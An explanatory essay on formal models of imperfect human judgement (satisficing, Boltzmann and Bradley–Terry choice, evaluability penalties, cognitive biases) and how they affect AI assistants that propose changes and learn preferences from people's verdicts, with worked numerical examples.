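# How models of human error affect what an AI system should propose

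## The setting: an AI proposes and a person judges

Many AI assistants propose an edit, a plan or a shortlist, and a person decides whether any of it takes effect. Research on this arrangement draws on economics, psychology and machine learning, and much of it concerns the mistakes people make when they decide. An assistant that uses a person's decisions to learn what she wants has to assume something about her mistakes, and that assumption changes what it should propose next.

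A programmer has a bug in her payment code, and an AI assistant can propose either a twelve-line patch that fixes it or a nine-hundred-line rewrite that also untangles the underlying design. The code changes only if she accepts the proposal. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) starts from much the same contrast. A sweeping reorganisation may improve the code more in principle but take too much effort to inspect, so a smaller patch that is easier to verify may be the more useful proposal.

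Each such offer is a *proposal*, and the person who rules on it is the *judge*. Two or more proposals shown together, for her to pick one, make a *menu*. The *value* of an option is how good it is by her own preferences, whether or not she sees it. Let the rewrite have the higher value here. She may turn it down all the same, because she has an hour before a meeting and nine hundred lines to read. (How easily she can judge a particular proposal from where she stands is its *evaluability*, and the rewrite's is poor.)

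### Bounded rationality

Her refusal isn't obviously a mistake. In the classical economic model, a chooser knows the alternatives, has a stable preference ordering over them, and can calculate which one ranks highest. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Herbert Simon (1955) saw no evidence that people perform these calculations in situations of any complexity. He proposed a chooser with limited information and computing power. This idea was named *bounded rationality* in 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry of that name.

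In Simon's model, a person sets an aspiration level, the lowest outcome they consider satisfactory, then looks through the alternatives in turn and takes the first that meets it. Simon gives the example of a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable and has to accept or reject each offer before he sees the next. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 are both satisfactory, so he takes whichever comes first. The aspiration level rises when satisfactory offers are easy to find and falls when they are scarce.

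The house seller also judges proposals, and his case shows why a rejection is hard to interpret. Simon calculates the seller's best acceptance price, which equals what the seller can expect to get by waiting. A seller who expects $17,000 from later buyers should refuse $16,000, even if he would much rather have $16,000 than the house. Likewise, the programmer who rejects a patch may mean that it is worse than her present code, or only that she expects something better on the next try. Simon adds that the calculation requires nearly complete information about future offers. A seller without it will start with a high price and adjust it as offers come in.

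Settling makes the chooser's problem much smaller. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each side, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. In two test positions, he cut the search to fewer than 100 variations by looking for a line of play that led to a clearly won position and stopping when he found one. In a second paper, published in 1956, he asked how simple a mechanism of choice could be and still serve a living thing, and he used the word *satisficing* for settling on what is good enough. Simon later summarized that paper, in a passage Collins quotes in *Simon's Models of My Life*, by saying that fairly simple mechanisms could keep an organism alive in an uncertain environment while it met several needs that can't be measured on a common scale.

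Simon insisted that "bounded rationality is not irrationality". Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, use the remark to distinguish his view from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's later research on biases, which treats departures from the classical model as faults in the chooser. In their review, satisficing typically does worse than optimising when the chooser knows every option and every probability. It can do better when she doesn't, or when the problem is too large for anyone to solve. Most programmers reviewing code are in the latter position.

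Thinking also takes time and effort. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry quotes a puzzle from the statistician Leonard Savage about a person who must bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the classical theory, the person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Similarly, a tidier module can be too small a gain to justify reading nine hundred lines. A judge's "errors" in this research are therefore best understood narrowly, as verdicts that depart from the values of the options. Refusing a rewrite can be an error in this sense even if it is a sensible use of her hour.

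### Recognising a good option and producing one

This arrangement makes sense mainly because judging a solution is usually easier than producing one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) attributes the difference to search, since producing a solution means finding it among a vast number of candidates, while checking involves only one. With a reliable check, anyone can produce a solution, if one exists, by testing candidates until one passes, so the extra work in producing is the search. (Whether a cleverer method can always avoid the search is the P versus NP question, an open problem in computer science.) The programmer with the bug, for example, can rerun a failing test in seconds but might need the afternoon to find the lines that would make it pass.

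The size of the gap depends on the task. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) gives the example of a hash, a function that scrambles any input into a short string. Computing a hash might show no gap, since the obvious way to check the answer is to compute it again, but finding an input that produces a given hash could show a very large one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) mentions a name that a person cannot recall but can pick from a list, and Shakespeare's prose, whose brilliance readers recognise but cannot explain, let alone reproduce. In cases like Shakespeare's, nobody has an exact check. Selecting by approximate judgement then raises the expected quality of the selected items, as *Rubric Curriculum RL* notes, but does not guarantee the quality of any one item.

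A long argument with one hidden flaw can remove the advantage. Someone who writes a false proof of 200 steps needs only one bad step that looks plausible, and the reader does not know where it is. If she has time to check 40 steps chosen at random, and never misses an error in a step she checks, she will still pass the flawed proof four times in five. A reviewer faces much the same problem with 900 lines of code that contain one bad line.

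Tools raise the limit on what a person can check but do not remove it. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) argues that when machine-checkable formal proofs are too long to inspect, people end up trusting the AI system they meant to evaluate. That seems too strong, because a proof checker can verify a proof regardless of who wrote it. The paper also objects that the specification may be wrong. This objection is better, because someone still has to read the statement the machine verified and decide whether it is the one she wanted.

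The programmer may not be able to avoid all this judging by writing down what she wants at the start. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), a study of language models, suggests one reason, which is that writing a specification from scratch is harder than applying one to something that already exists. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, De Peuter and Kaski (2022) make a similar point about human designers, whose goals are usually tacit and too complex for them to describe accurately. The assistant therefore has to infer the programmer's goals from her judgements.

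### What an assistant can learn from a verdict

Some numbers help here. Put the code as it stands at value 0 and the patch at 3. The rewrite is less certain: with probability 0.8 it is sound and worth 10 to her, and with probability 0.2 it breaks something that she discovers a month later, at a value of −5. Its *expected value* weights each outcome by its probability and adds them up:

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7

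These are her values, and the assistant is not given them. It has a *belief*, which in this literature means a probability for each possibility it considers. Suppose it considers two possibilities, that she cares about the long-run structure of her code or that she only wants the bug gone. Before seeing any evidence, the assistant gives each a probability of 0.5, which is its *prior* belief. It then proposes reorganising a single file, and she rejects the proposal. A programmer who cares about structure would accept it with probability 0.8, and one who only wants the fix would accept it with probability 0.3.

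Bayes' rule gives the new belief, the *posterior*. Multiply the prior for each possibility by the probability of the observed response under it, then rescale so that the results sum to one:

P(cares about structure | rejects) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 0.22

The result depends heavily on the figures 0.8 and 0.3, which come from an *error model*, an assumed rule that gives the probability of each judgement, given the values of the options. If we assumed instead that she judges faultlessly, anyone who cared about structure would certainly have accepted, so the same rejection would send the posterior to zero. No later response could raise it again, even if she had refused in a hurry, because Bayes' rule would multiply each new likelihood by zero. Zhu and colleagues apply Bayes' rule after every response, and the possibilities they consider cover both what the person wants and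 how hard she finds it to judge large changes.

*Preference learning* means estimating a person's values from her choices, comparisons or approvals. Its best-known use is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which developers use to turn a raw language model into an assistant. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and human raters mark which they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to score answers so that the scores predict the raters' choices. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring answers through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. They usually also penalize the language model for drifting too far from the model they started with.

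The raters in this procedure are the judges, and each pair of answers is a menu of two options. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that RLHF assumes a person's choices approximately maximise some numerical reward. The most common form of this assumption is *Boltzmann rationality*, which says that people are less likely to make a mistake the more reward it loses. If real raters err in some other way, the scores will be inaccurate, and the last stage of training optimises for them.

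### The assistance game

In RLHF as described here, the system learns first and helps afterwards. In an *assistance game*, it does both at once. The two players, a person and an assistant, share the objective of making the outcome as good as possible by the person's values, but only the person knows those values. The assistant has to infer them from what she does while trying to help her, so it sometimes has reason to ask or wait before acting. De Peuter and Kaski describe an early version, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In that version, the assistant need not know the person's values, but it is assumed to know in advance everything else behind her behaviour, including her biases.

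De Peuter and Kaski drop that assumption. Their assistant only gives advice, such as "have you considered doing this?", and infers the person's values and biases together from her reactions. In their model, the person first picks the best action she can think of by herself, then decides whether to switch to the advised one. Recognising a better action is easier than producing one, so the model allows the two choices different levels of precision. In simulated tests on planning a day trip and managing a stock of products, with no human judges, an assistant that inferred biases did better than one that ignored them. De Peuter and Kaski also count it as an advantage that the person can quickly reject bad advice. That is fair for the twelve-line patch, but much less clear for a rewrite with its one fault on line 640.

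In the version that Zhu and colleagues study, the assistant receives a reward only at the end, equal to the value of the finished design to the person. A rejected proposal therefore uses up a turn but may still be worth making if the person's response improves later proposals. A *probe* is a proposal made partly to learn from the person's response.

Now suppose the programmer does care about structure, but the assistant still starts from even odds. The probabilities below continue the same invented example.

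| Proposal | Value to her | Chance she accepts, if she cares about structure | Chance she accepts, if she only wants the fix | Belief that she cares, after "yes" | Belief that she cares, after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 3 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reorganise one file | 5 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Rewrite | 7 (expected) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.49 |

The rewrite is the best option for her, but she is most likely to accept the patch. The assistant would learn nothing from her answer to the patch, because both kinds of programmer would accept it equally often. The one-file reorganisation is the most informative proposal. A "yes" to the rewrite would also be informative, but the assistant would rarely get one.

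If the judge never made mistakes, the first conflict would disappear, because the assistant could show her all three options at once and she would pick the rewrite. Since she does make mistakes, the assistant has to decide how much value to give up for a proposal she is likely to accept, and how many turns to use finding out what she wants. Those trade-offs depend on the acceptance probabilities as much as on her values. If she could read large changes as easily as small ones, her probability of accepting the rewrite might be 0.90 instead of 0.10, and the assistant should probably just offer it.

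## Formal models of a person who judges options imperfectly

The acceptance probabilities in the programmer's table were made up. To calculate them from her values, an assistant needs an error model, and researchers have proposed many. Some give nearly identical probabilities and differ only in how they explain her mistakes, while others differ in which proposals they predict she will get wrong.

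### Value plus noise

A *random utility* model supposes that the judge perceives each option's value with a random error added:

perceived value of option i = vᵢ + εᵢ

The person picks whichever option looks best to her. All her mistakes come from misperceiving the options' values, and she makes more of them when two values are close together.

The exact predictions depend on how the errors are distributed. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone used Gaussian (bell-curve) errors in the 1920s. If each error has standard deviation s, the difference between two independent errors has standard deviation s√2, so

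P(A over B) = Φ((v_A − v_B) / (s√2))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below x. Chu and Ghahramani brought this form into preference learning in 2005, according to *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes* (2023). The logistic form uses the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) instead:

P(A over B) = σ(β(v_A − v_B))

The Bradley–Terry model follows from errors with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. This model is the usual choice for training reward models in RLHF.

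The two forms are hard to tell apart when the gap in value is small. If both are set so that an option one unit better wins 73% of the time, an option three units better wins 97% of the time under the Gaussian form and 95% under the logistic. At six units, the Gaussian judge picks the worse option about once in 9,000 tries, and the logistic judge about once in 400. A single careless click on the worse option therefore counts more than 20 times as heavily against a six-unit gap under the Gaussian form as under the logistic.

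If her errors are independent and equally spread for every option, her choices between some pairs of options also limit her choices between others. Suppose she picks the patch over the one-file reorganisation 70% of the time, and the reorganisation over leaving the code alone 80% of the time. She must then pick the patch over leaving the code alone at least 80% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses this condition, *strong stochastic transitivity*, as a test, and every language model it examined violated the condition on every dataset. This result is not evidence about people. Errors that are correlated across options can also violate the condition, so the paper is too broad in attributing it to all random utility models.

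An inconsistent judge need not be misperceiving anything. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, pair the value-plus-noise model with a second one, limited discernibility, in which a person can't tell apart options whose values are too close. They also consider a person who has to choose between options that she finds incomparable. She may pick one today and the other tomorrow, and an observer would put the reversal down to error. (The Mallows model, which matters for longer lists, applies the noise to whole rankings instead of single values.)

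### The Boltzmann rule

The Boltzmann rule covers menus of any size:

P(i) = exp(β vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β vⱼ)

Take three options worth 3, 2 and 0, with β = 1. Their exponentials are 20.1, 7.4 and 1, which add up to 28.5. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. Other levels of sharpness give very different judges:

| β | Picks the option worth 3 | Picks the option worth 2 | Picks the option worth 0 |
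|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0001 |

Only differences in value affect the choice probabilities, so adding 100 to every option's value leaves them unchanged. Doubling every value and halving β also leaves them unchanged, so choices alone can't distinguish a careful judge with mild preferences from a careless one with strong preferences.

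Under the rule, the odds between any two options depend only on the values of those two options. This is the choice axiom that Duncan Luce published in 1959. It also fixes how pairwise choices combine, because the logarithms of the odds must add, as *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. In the programmer's case, odds of 7 to 3 and 4 to 1 multiply to 28 to 3, so she would pick the patch over leaving the code alone 90% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity required only that she do so at least 80% of the time. The Gaussian form gives 91%, so an experimenter would need thousands of choices to tell the two forms apart on this point.

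A random utility model with independent Gumbel errors produces exactly the Boltzmann rule. The same rule also follows if the judge perceives values correctly but thinking takes effort.

### The rule as a price on thinking

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, start with a person's *default response*, the probabilities p₀(i) with which she would choose each option i if she made no effort. Deliberation changes these to p(i), at a cost. They assume that the cost of settling on an event depends only on how probable it was, that costs add up over successive steps, and that less probable events cost more. Only a logarithm satisfies all three assumptions, so the cost of settling on an event of probability p is −(1/β) log p, where β is a positive constant. They compare this to compressing a gas of one molecule in a box, where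 each halving of the space takes the same amount of work.

The judge then maximises expected value minus the cost of leaving her default:

Σ p(i) vᵢ − (1/β) Σ p(i) log[p(i)/p₀(i)]

The second sum is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. To solve the problem, differentiate with respect to each p(i) and set the result equal to a constant λ, which keeps the probabilities summing to one:

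vᵢ − (1/β)(log[p(i)/p₀(i)] + 1) = λ

Rearranging gives

p(i) = p₀(i) exp(β vᵢ) / Σⱼ p₀(j) exp(β vⱼ)

If the default gives every option the same probability, p₀ cancels and leaves the ordinary Boltzmann rule. *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) also points this out.

The earlier menu shows the trade-off between choosing well and thinking less. With values of 3, 2 and 0, β = 1 and an even default, the Boltzmann judge gets an expected value of 2.635, minus a penalty of 0.385 for thinking, which leaves 2.25. If she always found the best option, she would get 3 minus a penalty of 1.10, which leaves 1.90. Choosing at random requires no thinking and yields 1.67.

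A lopsided default strongly affects what she accepts. Suppose the programmer would reject four proposals in five without looking at them. At β = 1, she then has a 40% chance of accepting a proposal worth one unit more than her present code, so she rejects a real improvement more often than not. The plain Boltzmann rule can't produce this result for any β ≥ 0, because it always gives the better of two options at least an even chance. As β falls to zero, her chance of accepting a proposal approaches her default of one in five, whereas under the plain rule it approaches one half.

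The derivation shows that Boltzmann choice is sensible for someone whose thinking carries this particular penalty. A different penalty would give a different rule, and experiments are needed to test whether this one describes people.

### Duplicates and decoys

Luce's axiom has a well-known counterexample. A commuter likes driving and taking the red bus equally, so she does each half the time. The bus company then paints half its fleet blue. She now has three options of equal value, and the Boltzmann rule gives each a probability of one third. Her predicted chance of taking a bus therefore rises from one half to two thirds, though only the color of some buses has changed. She would presumably still drive half the time.

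An assistant that adds near-identical options to its menus would have the same problem. If one patch is worth 3 and another 2, the rule predicts that at β = 1 the programmer picks the better patch 73% of the time. Adding a copy of the weaker patch with one variable renamed lowers that to 58%. With ten versions of the weaker patch in the menu, it drops to 21%.

At least two changes repair this. In a random utility model, copies of a patch can share the same error, because someone who misreads one will misread the others. The better patch then keeps its 73%. In Ortega and Braun's version, the copies can split one option's share of the default, which also leaves the better patch at 73%. Both repairs require someone to judge how alike two options are, and real proposals are rarely exact copies.

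Decoys are a bigger problem for the Boltzmann rule. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with a choice between trips to Paris and London, both with free coffee. Suppose 70% of people choose Paris and 30% London. The organiser adds a third trip, identical to the London one but without the coffee, and the share choosing London with coffee rises to 40%. These figures are hypothetical, but researchers have observed the effect many times, in individuals as well as in averages, and even in jays and honeybees. The Boltzmann rule predicts the opposite. If the coffee is worth 0.2 units of utility and β = 1, the share choosing London with coffee should fall from 30% to about 24%.

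Shared errors can't explain the decoy's influence. In any random utility model, a new option leaves the perceived values of the old ones unchanged, so it can make them chosen less often but never more often. Psychologists call the decoy's influence the attraction effect, one of several *context effects*. In the compromise effect, an option is chosen more often when the menu makes it the middle one. In the similarity effect, a new option draws its share mainly from the option it resembles, as the blue bus does.

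De Peuter and colleagues build on a model by Andrew Howes and others in which a person has stable preferences but judges her options from unreliable evidence. She has two kinds of evidence, a rough estimate of each option's overall value and a set of comparisons between options on single attributes. She combines them and picks the option with the highest expected value. London with coffee clearly beats London without it, and that comparison is good evidence that London with coffee is worth having, so she raises her estimate of its value.

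### Searching and recognising

None of these models separates finding an option from approving one. De Peuter and Kaski do so with two sharpness parameters. Their judge first chooses an action a on her own, with probability

P(a) ∝ p₀(a) exp(β₁ Q(a))

where Q(a) is the value she expects from the action, including its later consequences. She then hears the advice a′ and switches to it with probability

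P(switch from a to a′) = σ(β₂(Q(a′) − Q(a)))

If β₂ is larger than β₁, the judge recognises better than she searches.

Suppose a programmer's three possible actions are worth 3, 2 and 0, with β₁ = 0.3, β₂ = 2 and an even default. By herself she finds the best action 47% of the time. If the assistant recommends that action, she keeps it if she had already found it, and switches to it with probability 0.88 from the second-best action and 0.998 from the worst, so she takes it 96% of the time overall. If the assistant recommends the worst action instead, her chance of taking it rises only from 18.9% to 19.7%. A single Boltzmann rule would need a sharpness of about 3 to match the 96%, which would imply that she hardly needs advice.

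In this model, her response also depends on her own idea, so a rejection may only mean that she has something better in mind, as it could for Simon's house seller. For design problems, De Peuter and Kaski add a third step in which she can decide to change nothing.

β₂ doesn't vary with the recommendation, however. The judge weighs a nine-hundred-line rewrite as sharply as a twelve-line patch.

### Proposals that are hard to evaluate

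Zhu and colleagues put the size of the proposal into the default response. With only two possible answers, the formula from Ortega and Braun's problem becomes

P(accept) = σ(β × value gain + λ)

where λ is the logarithm of her default odds of accepting. Zhu and colleagues set λ = −α g(d). Here d is the distance between the proposal and what she has now (the number of changed lines, say), α is the strength of the penalty, and g is a function that starts at zero and never decreases. Writing ρ for α/β gives their *evaluability model*:

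P(accept) = σ(β[value gain − ρ g(d)])

The chance of acceptance passes one half when the gain equals ρ g(d), so a more distant proposal needs a larger gain to reach that chance. The function g can be nonlinear, since a moderately larger edit can be disproportionately harder to assess.

The earlier table fits this formula. With β = 1, the table's acceptance probabilities for a programmer who cares about structure correspond to penalties of about 0.06 for the patch, 3.6 for the one-file reorganisation and 9.2 for the rewrite. If her values stay the same but ρ halves, perhaps because she has a free afternoon, the patch stays at 95%, the reorganisation rises from 80% to 96%, and the rewrite rises from 10% to 92%.

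Zhu and colleagues chose a penalty that grows with distance because of evidence that people prefer the status quo more strongly when a proposed change is bigger. The choice is plausible, but it implies that reviewers will almost never accept a distant proposal that is also harmful. With a gain of −5 and a penalty of 9.2, the probability of acceptance is below one in a million. I expect this to be wrong for some reviewers, which matters for safety.

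Difficulty could instead lower β, making verdicts on hard proposals nearly random. At β = 0.1 and with no penalty, the judge has a 38% chance of accepting the same harmful rewrite. The reader of the 200-step proof is much closer to this second judge, because she accepted by default whatever she had found no fault with. The evaluability model describes people who reject proposals they can't check, and λ would have to be positive for it to describe people who accept them.

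### Systematic errors

A default can make errors lean in a particular direction. The judge can also miscalculate an option's value. Most formal models of bias represent this by keeping the Boltzmann rule but replacing the true value vᵢ with the value she calculates from a mistaken picture of the problem.

In De Peuter and Kaski's simulated designers, *anchoring* is a resistance to large changes. In their day-trip task, an anchored designer never considers adding a sight more than 500 metres from the current route. This limit is stricter than Zhu and colleagues' penalty, because no gain in value can overcome it. Psychologists use the word more broadly, for any first impression that a person fails to revise enough. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who sees asthma on a patient's chart and then discounts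 signs of heart failure.

*Optimism* shifts an estimate in one direction. In De Peuter and Kaski's inventory task, the simulated manager should consider the full range of possible demand but uses a single number, the mean plus θ standard deviations. If demand averages 10 units with a standard deviation of 3, a manager with θ = 1 plans for 13 and pays to store what she can't sell. A manager with a negative θ is pessimistic and runs out of stock.

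*False beliefs* can make a person who chooses well appear to choose badly. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a person walking towards a noodle shop that has closed. Her route is sensible if she doesn't know it has closed. In the paper's model, she assigns a probability to each possible state of the world, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and chooses by expected value under them.

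The same paper covers *hyperbolic discounting*, which makes people change their minds as a reward comes near. If a reward d days away is worth 1/(1 + d) of its face value, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 to them now. If both rewards are delayed by 30 days, the preference reverses, because the $110 is now worth $3.44 and the $100 is worth $3.23. Evans and colleagues distinguish a naive person, who doesn't foresee the reversal, from a sophisticated one, who does. On the way to a vegetarian café, the naive person takes the short route past a doughnut shop and gives in, while the sophisticated person takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

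*Fading memory* is another source of false beliefs. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, model a person whose memory of past observations decays or changes, and who then reasons correctly from what is left. Their everyday example is someone looking for her phone in several unlikely places. Because a memory can change long after the event, her beliefs can shift even when she learns nothing new.

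*Short planning horizons* make people ignore later consequences. De Peuter and Kaski's simulated people search only a limited number of steps ahead. Suppose a rewrite causes the programmer 2 units of disruption in the first week and brings her 3 units of benefit in each of the next three weeks, for a net gain of 7. At β = 1, a programmer who looks one week ahead sees a loss of 2 and accepts with probability 0.12. With a two-week horizon she accepts with probability 0.73, and with a four-week horizon she almost always accepts.

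Some of these errors fade with experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) describes a judge who applies the Boltzmann rule to her current estimate of the values, which approaches the truth over time. Errors in that estimate make her early verdicts more misleading than her later ones, even though β never changes.

### Which errors average out

To compare these errors, write the gain that the judge perceives in a proposal as

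true gain + b + εₜ

where εₜ is a fresh error on each verdict and b is a bias that stays the same. Let the true gain be 1 and β be 1, and suppose she judges the proposal 25 times, starting afresh each time. With no bias, each verdict is right with probability 0.73 and the majority is right with probability 0.993. If b is −2, each verdict is right with probability 0.27, and the majority is right less than 1% of the time. Repetition makes the biased judge more consistent, and she is consistently wrong.

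Asking more people helps only if their biases differ. De Peuter and Kaski drew the optimism of their simulated managers from a distribution centred on zero, so in a large enough group, optimism and pessimism would roughly cancel. An aversion to large changes won't cancel if nearly everyone has it to some degree.

| Error | Many verdicts from one judge | Verdicts from many judges |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise on every verdict | Averages out | Averages out |
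| A fixed misreading that differs from person to person | Stays | Roughly averages out |
| Optimism in some, pessimism in others | Stays | Roughly averages out |
| A false belief that most people share | Stays until they learn better | Stays |
| A common default against large changes | Stays | Stays |

A fixed bias does less harm when it is the same for every option. If the programmer marks down every proposal by two units, she will accept too few of them, but she will still accept better ones more often. When she chooses only among proposals, the markdown has no effect on her choice. A penalty that grows with distance can reverse the order, so that she accepts the patch more often than the better rewrite.

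If many people each judge a proposal once, their verdicts can't show whether the noise varies from one judgement to the next or is fixed for each person. Suppose 73 people in 100 accept a proposal. Each of the 100 may have had a 73% chance of accepting it, or 73 of them may accept it every time and 27 never. The random utility formula fits both cases equally well, and only repeated judgements from the same people can distinguish them.

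### How well the models fit people

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) tested the Boltzmann rule on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup. The players' goal was known, so the model only had to predict their next moves. It did no better than random guessing in all three kitchen layouts.

Laidlaw and Dragan attribute the standard Boltzmann model's prediction errors to its assumption that each mistake is independent of the last. Someone who took the longer route to work four days running will probably take it on the fifth, yet the standard model, given only her goal of getting to work, keeps predicting the shortest route. Their alternative applies the Boltzmann formula to whole policies, which are complete plans for every situation, and assumes that a person keeps to the policy she has picked. In a kitchen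 game lasting under three minutes, it adapted to players well enough to predict them almost as accurately as a model trained on a large body of human play. This result is good evidence that people's errors persist, but it doesn't rule out the Boltzmann rule for verdicts, because moving around a kitchen is very different from accepting or rejecting a patch.

De Peuter and colleagues used four datasets of ordinary human choices to compare the Bradley–Terry model with a context logit, which learns how the other options change the weight of each attribute. They also tested a neural-network version of Howes's noisy-comparison model, and a combination of that model and the context logit. The scores below measure how badly each model predicted choices it hadn't seen, so lower is better.

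| What people chose between | Bradley–Terry | Context logit | Noisy comparison | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three hotels | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
| Two voting districts | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
| Six cars | 7,414 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
| Three rental properties | 103,669 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |

Bradley–Terry ranked near last in every comparison, but the best model improved on it by only 2% to 6%. Some of these studies used menus designed to provoke context effects, so the gap may be smaller on everyday menus.

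Bradley–Terry did much worse in a second comparison, which used people's judgments of how compact voting districts looked. People had compared the districts in pairs, and small groups had separately ranked six sets of districts. De Peuter and colleagues measured how well the values each model inferred from the pairwise choices agreed with those rankings, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Bradley–Terry scored 0.16, the context logit 0.29 and the noisy-comparison model 0.62. Six sets is a small sample, and the noisy-comparison model had the benefit of prior assumptions that its designers chose. Even so, a model can apparently predict choices almost as well as its rivals and still get the values behind them badly wrong.

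Later work has examined whether one level of sharpness fits every problem. *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024) studied people playing matrix games, in which a table gives the payoff for each pair of moves. Its baseline applied a Boltzmann-like rule with the same noise in every game, and the models predicted better when their parameters could vary by game. This fits the idea that sharpness depends on how hard the problem is. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) examines Luce's axiom on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between chatbots' answers, and finds that the axiom's failures occur among similar chatbots.

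The evidence is more favorable to the assumption that people have stable values at all. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) examined individuals whose choices from menus came close to fitting a single ranking but didn't fit one exactly. For the typical person in this group, only one ranking fit best, and its distance score was almost always just 1 or 2. Most of these fits were also closer than random choice would plausibly produce. The result excludes people whose choices came nowhere near a ranking, so it doesn't show how common stable values are.

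Horter and colleagues let sharpness vary from one verdict to the next. A language model estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the rater's choice, and they then set

β = σ(k(θ − D))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which a verdict starts to lose much of its weight and k controls how abruptly that happens. They tested this on simulated raters, who by default gave the biased answer three times out of four, so their results concern the training method and not how people err.

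The paper's opening example shows the limits of such a correction. Most people who are told about Linda, a former student activist, think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When β is zero or positive, the Boltzmann rule gives the correct answer at least an even chance, so it can't predict that most people will choose the wrong one. Setting β near zero only makes the assistant ignore these judgments. To learn from them, it would need a model of the direction of the bias.

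## Inferring preferences from imperfect judgements

An assistant that learns preferences has to infer values from the verdicts it observes. It can try different values and use an error model's formula to calculate how probable each would have made those verdicts. That probability, as a function of the values, is the *likelihood*.

### Comparisons

For comparisons, the usual likelihood is the Bradley–Terry formula, σ(β(v_A − v_B)), which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Suppose the programmer compares two styles of patch, A and B, 100 times and picks A 88 times. Writing x for β(v_A − v_B), the logarithm of the likelihood is

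88 log σ(x) + 12 log σ(−x)

The likelihood peaks where σ(x) = 0.88, so the gap between A and B is x = log(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2. If she also picks B over a third style, C, 73 times in 100, the gap between B and C is about 1. The gaps add up to about 3, so the model predicts that she would pick A over C 95% of the time, even though she has not been asked to compare them.

If she picks A all 100 times, a larger gap x always fits better, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. Analysts can add a prior that makes very large gaps improbable, but then the prior mostly determines the estimated gap.

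Developers who train reward models can't count verdicts in this way, because most pairs of answers get only one verdict or a few. Instead, they train a neural network to give every answer a score r. They usually set β to 1 and adjust the network to reduce

−log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

summed over all the verdicts. Similar answers tend to get similar scores, so a verdict on one pair also shifts the scores of answers that no rater has seen. If the network already scores the preferred answer 2 points higher, the penalty is 0.13 and the correction is small. If it scores that answer 2 points lower, the penalty is 2.13 and the push on the scores is about seven times as strong.

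Raters normally compare answers to the same prompt, so adding 10 points to the score of every answer to one prompt would not change how well the scores fit the raters' judgements. The scores therefore can't be used to compare answers to different prompts. This is harmless when developers use the scores to choose among answers to a single prompt, but it would matter for an assistant that showed a proposal only if its score passed a fixed threshold.

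### Other responses as choices

People also reveal preferences without comparing anything. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many kinds of behaviour as a choice from a set, even when nobody presented the set. Their method, which they wrote for robots, needs two ingredients. One is the set C of options the person could have chosen. The other is a *grounding function* ψ, which translates each option into outcomes that have a value. The Boltzmann rule then gives the likelihood of her choice c:

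P(c) = exp(β E[v(ψ(c))]) / Σ exp(β E[v(ψ(c′))])

where E is the expected value over the outcomes and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. A comparison is the simplest case, with two options that are themselves the outcomes. The table applies the method to the programmer.

| What she does | Options the assistant assumes she had | What her choice suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Picks patch A over patch B | A or B | A is worth more to her than B |
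| Stops the assistant halfway through a change | Stop it or let it finish | The half-changed code is worth more than the finished change |
| Edits a proposal | All the edits she could have made | Her version is worth more than the others within reach |
| Writes "leave the tests alone" | All the instructions she might have given | The changes this instruction allows are, on average, better than those another would allow |
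| Gives a proposal a thumbs-down | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | The proposal is worse than what she expected |

The last row depends on experiments showing that people reward and punish relative to their expectations. A thumbs-down therefore reflects what the person expected as well as what the AI proposed, which makes it as hard to interpret as a refusal from Simon's house seller.

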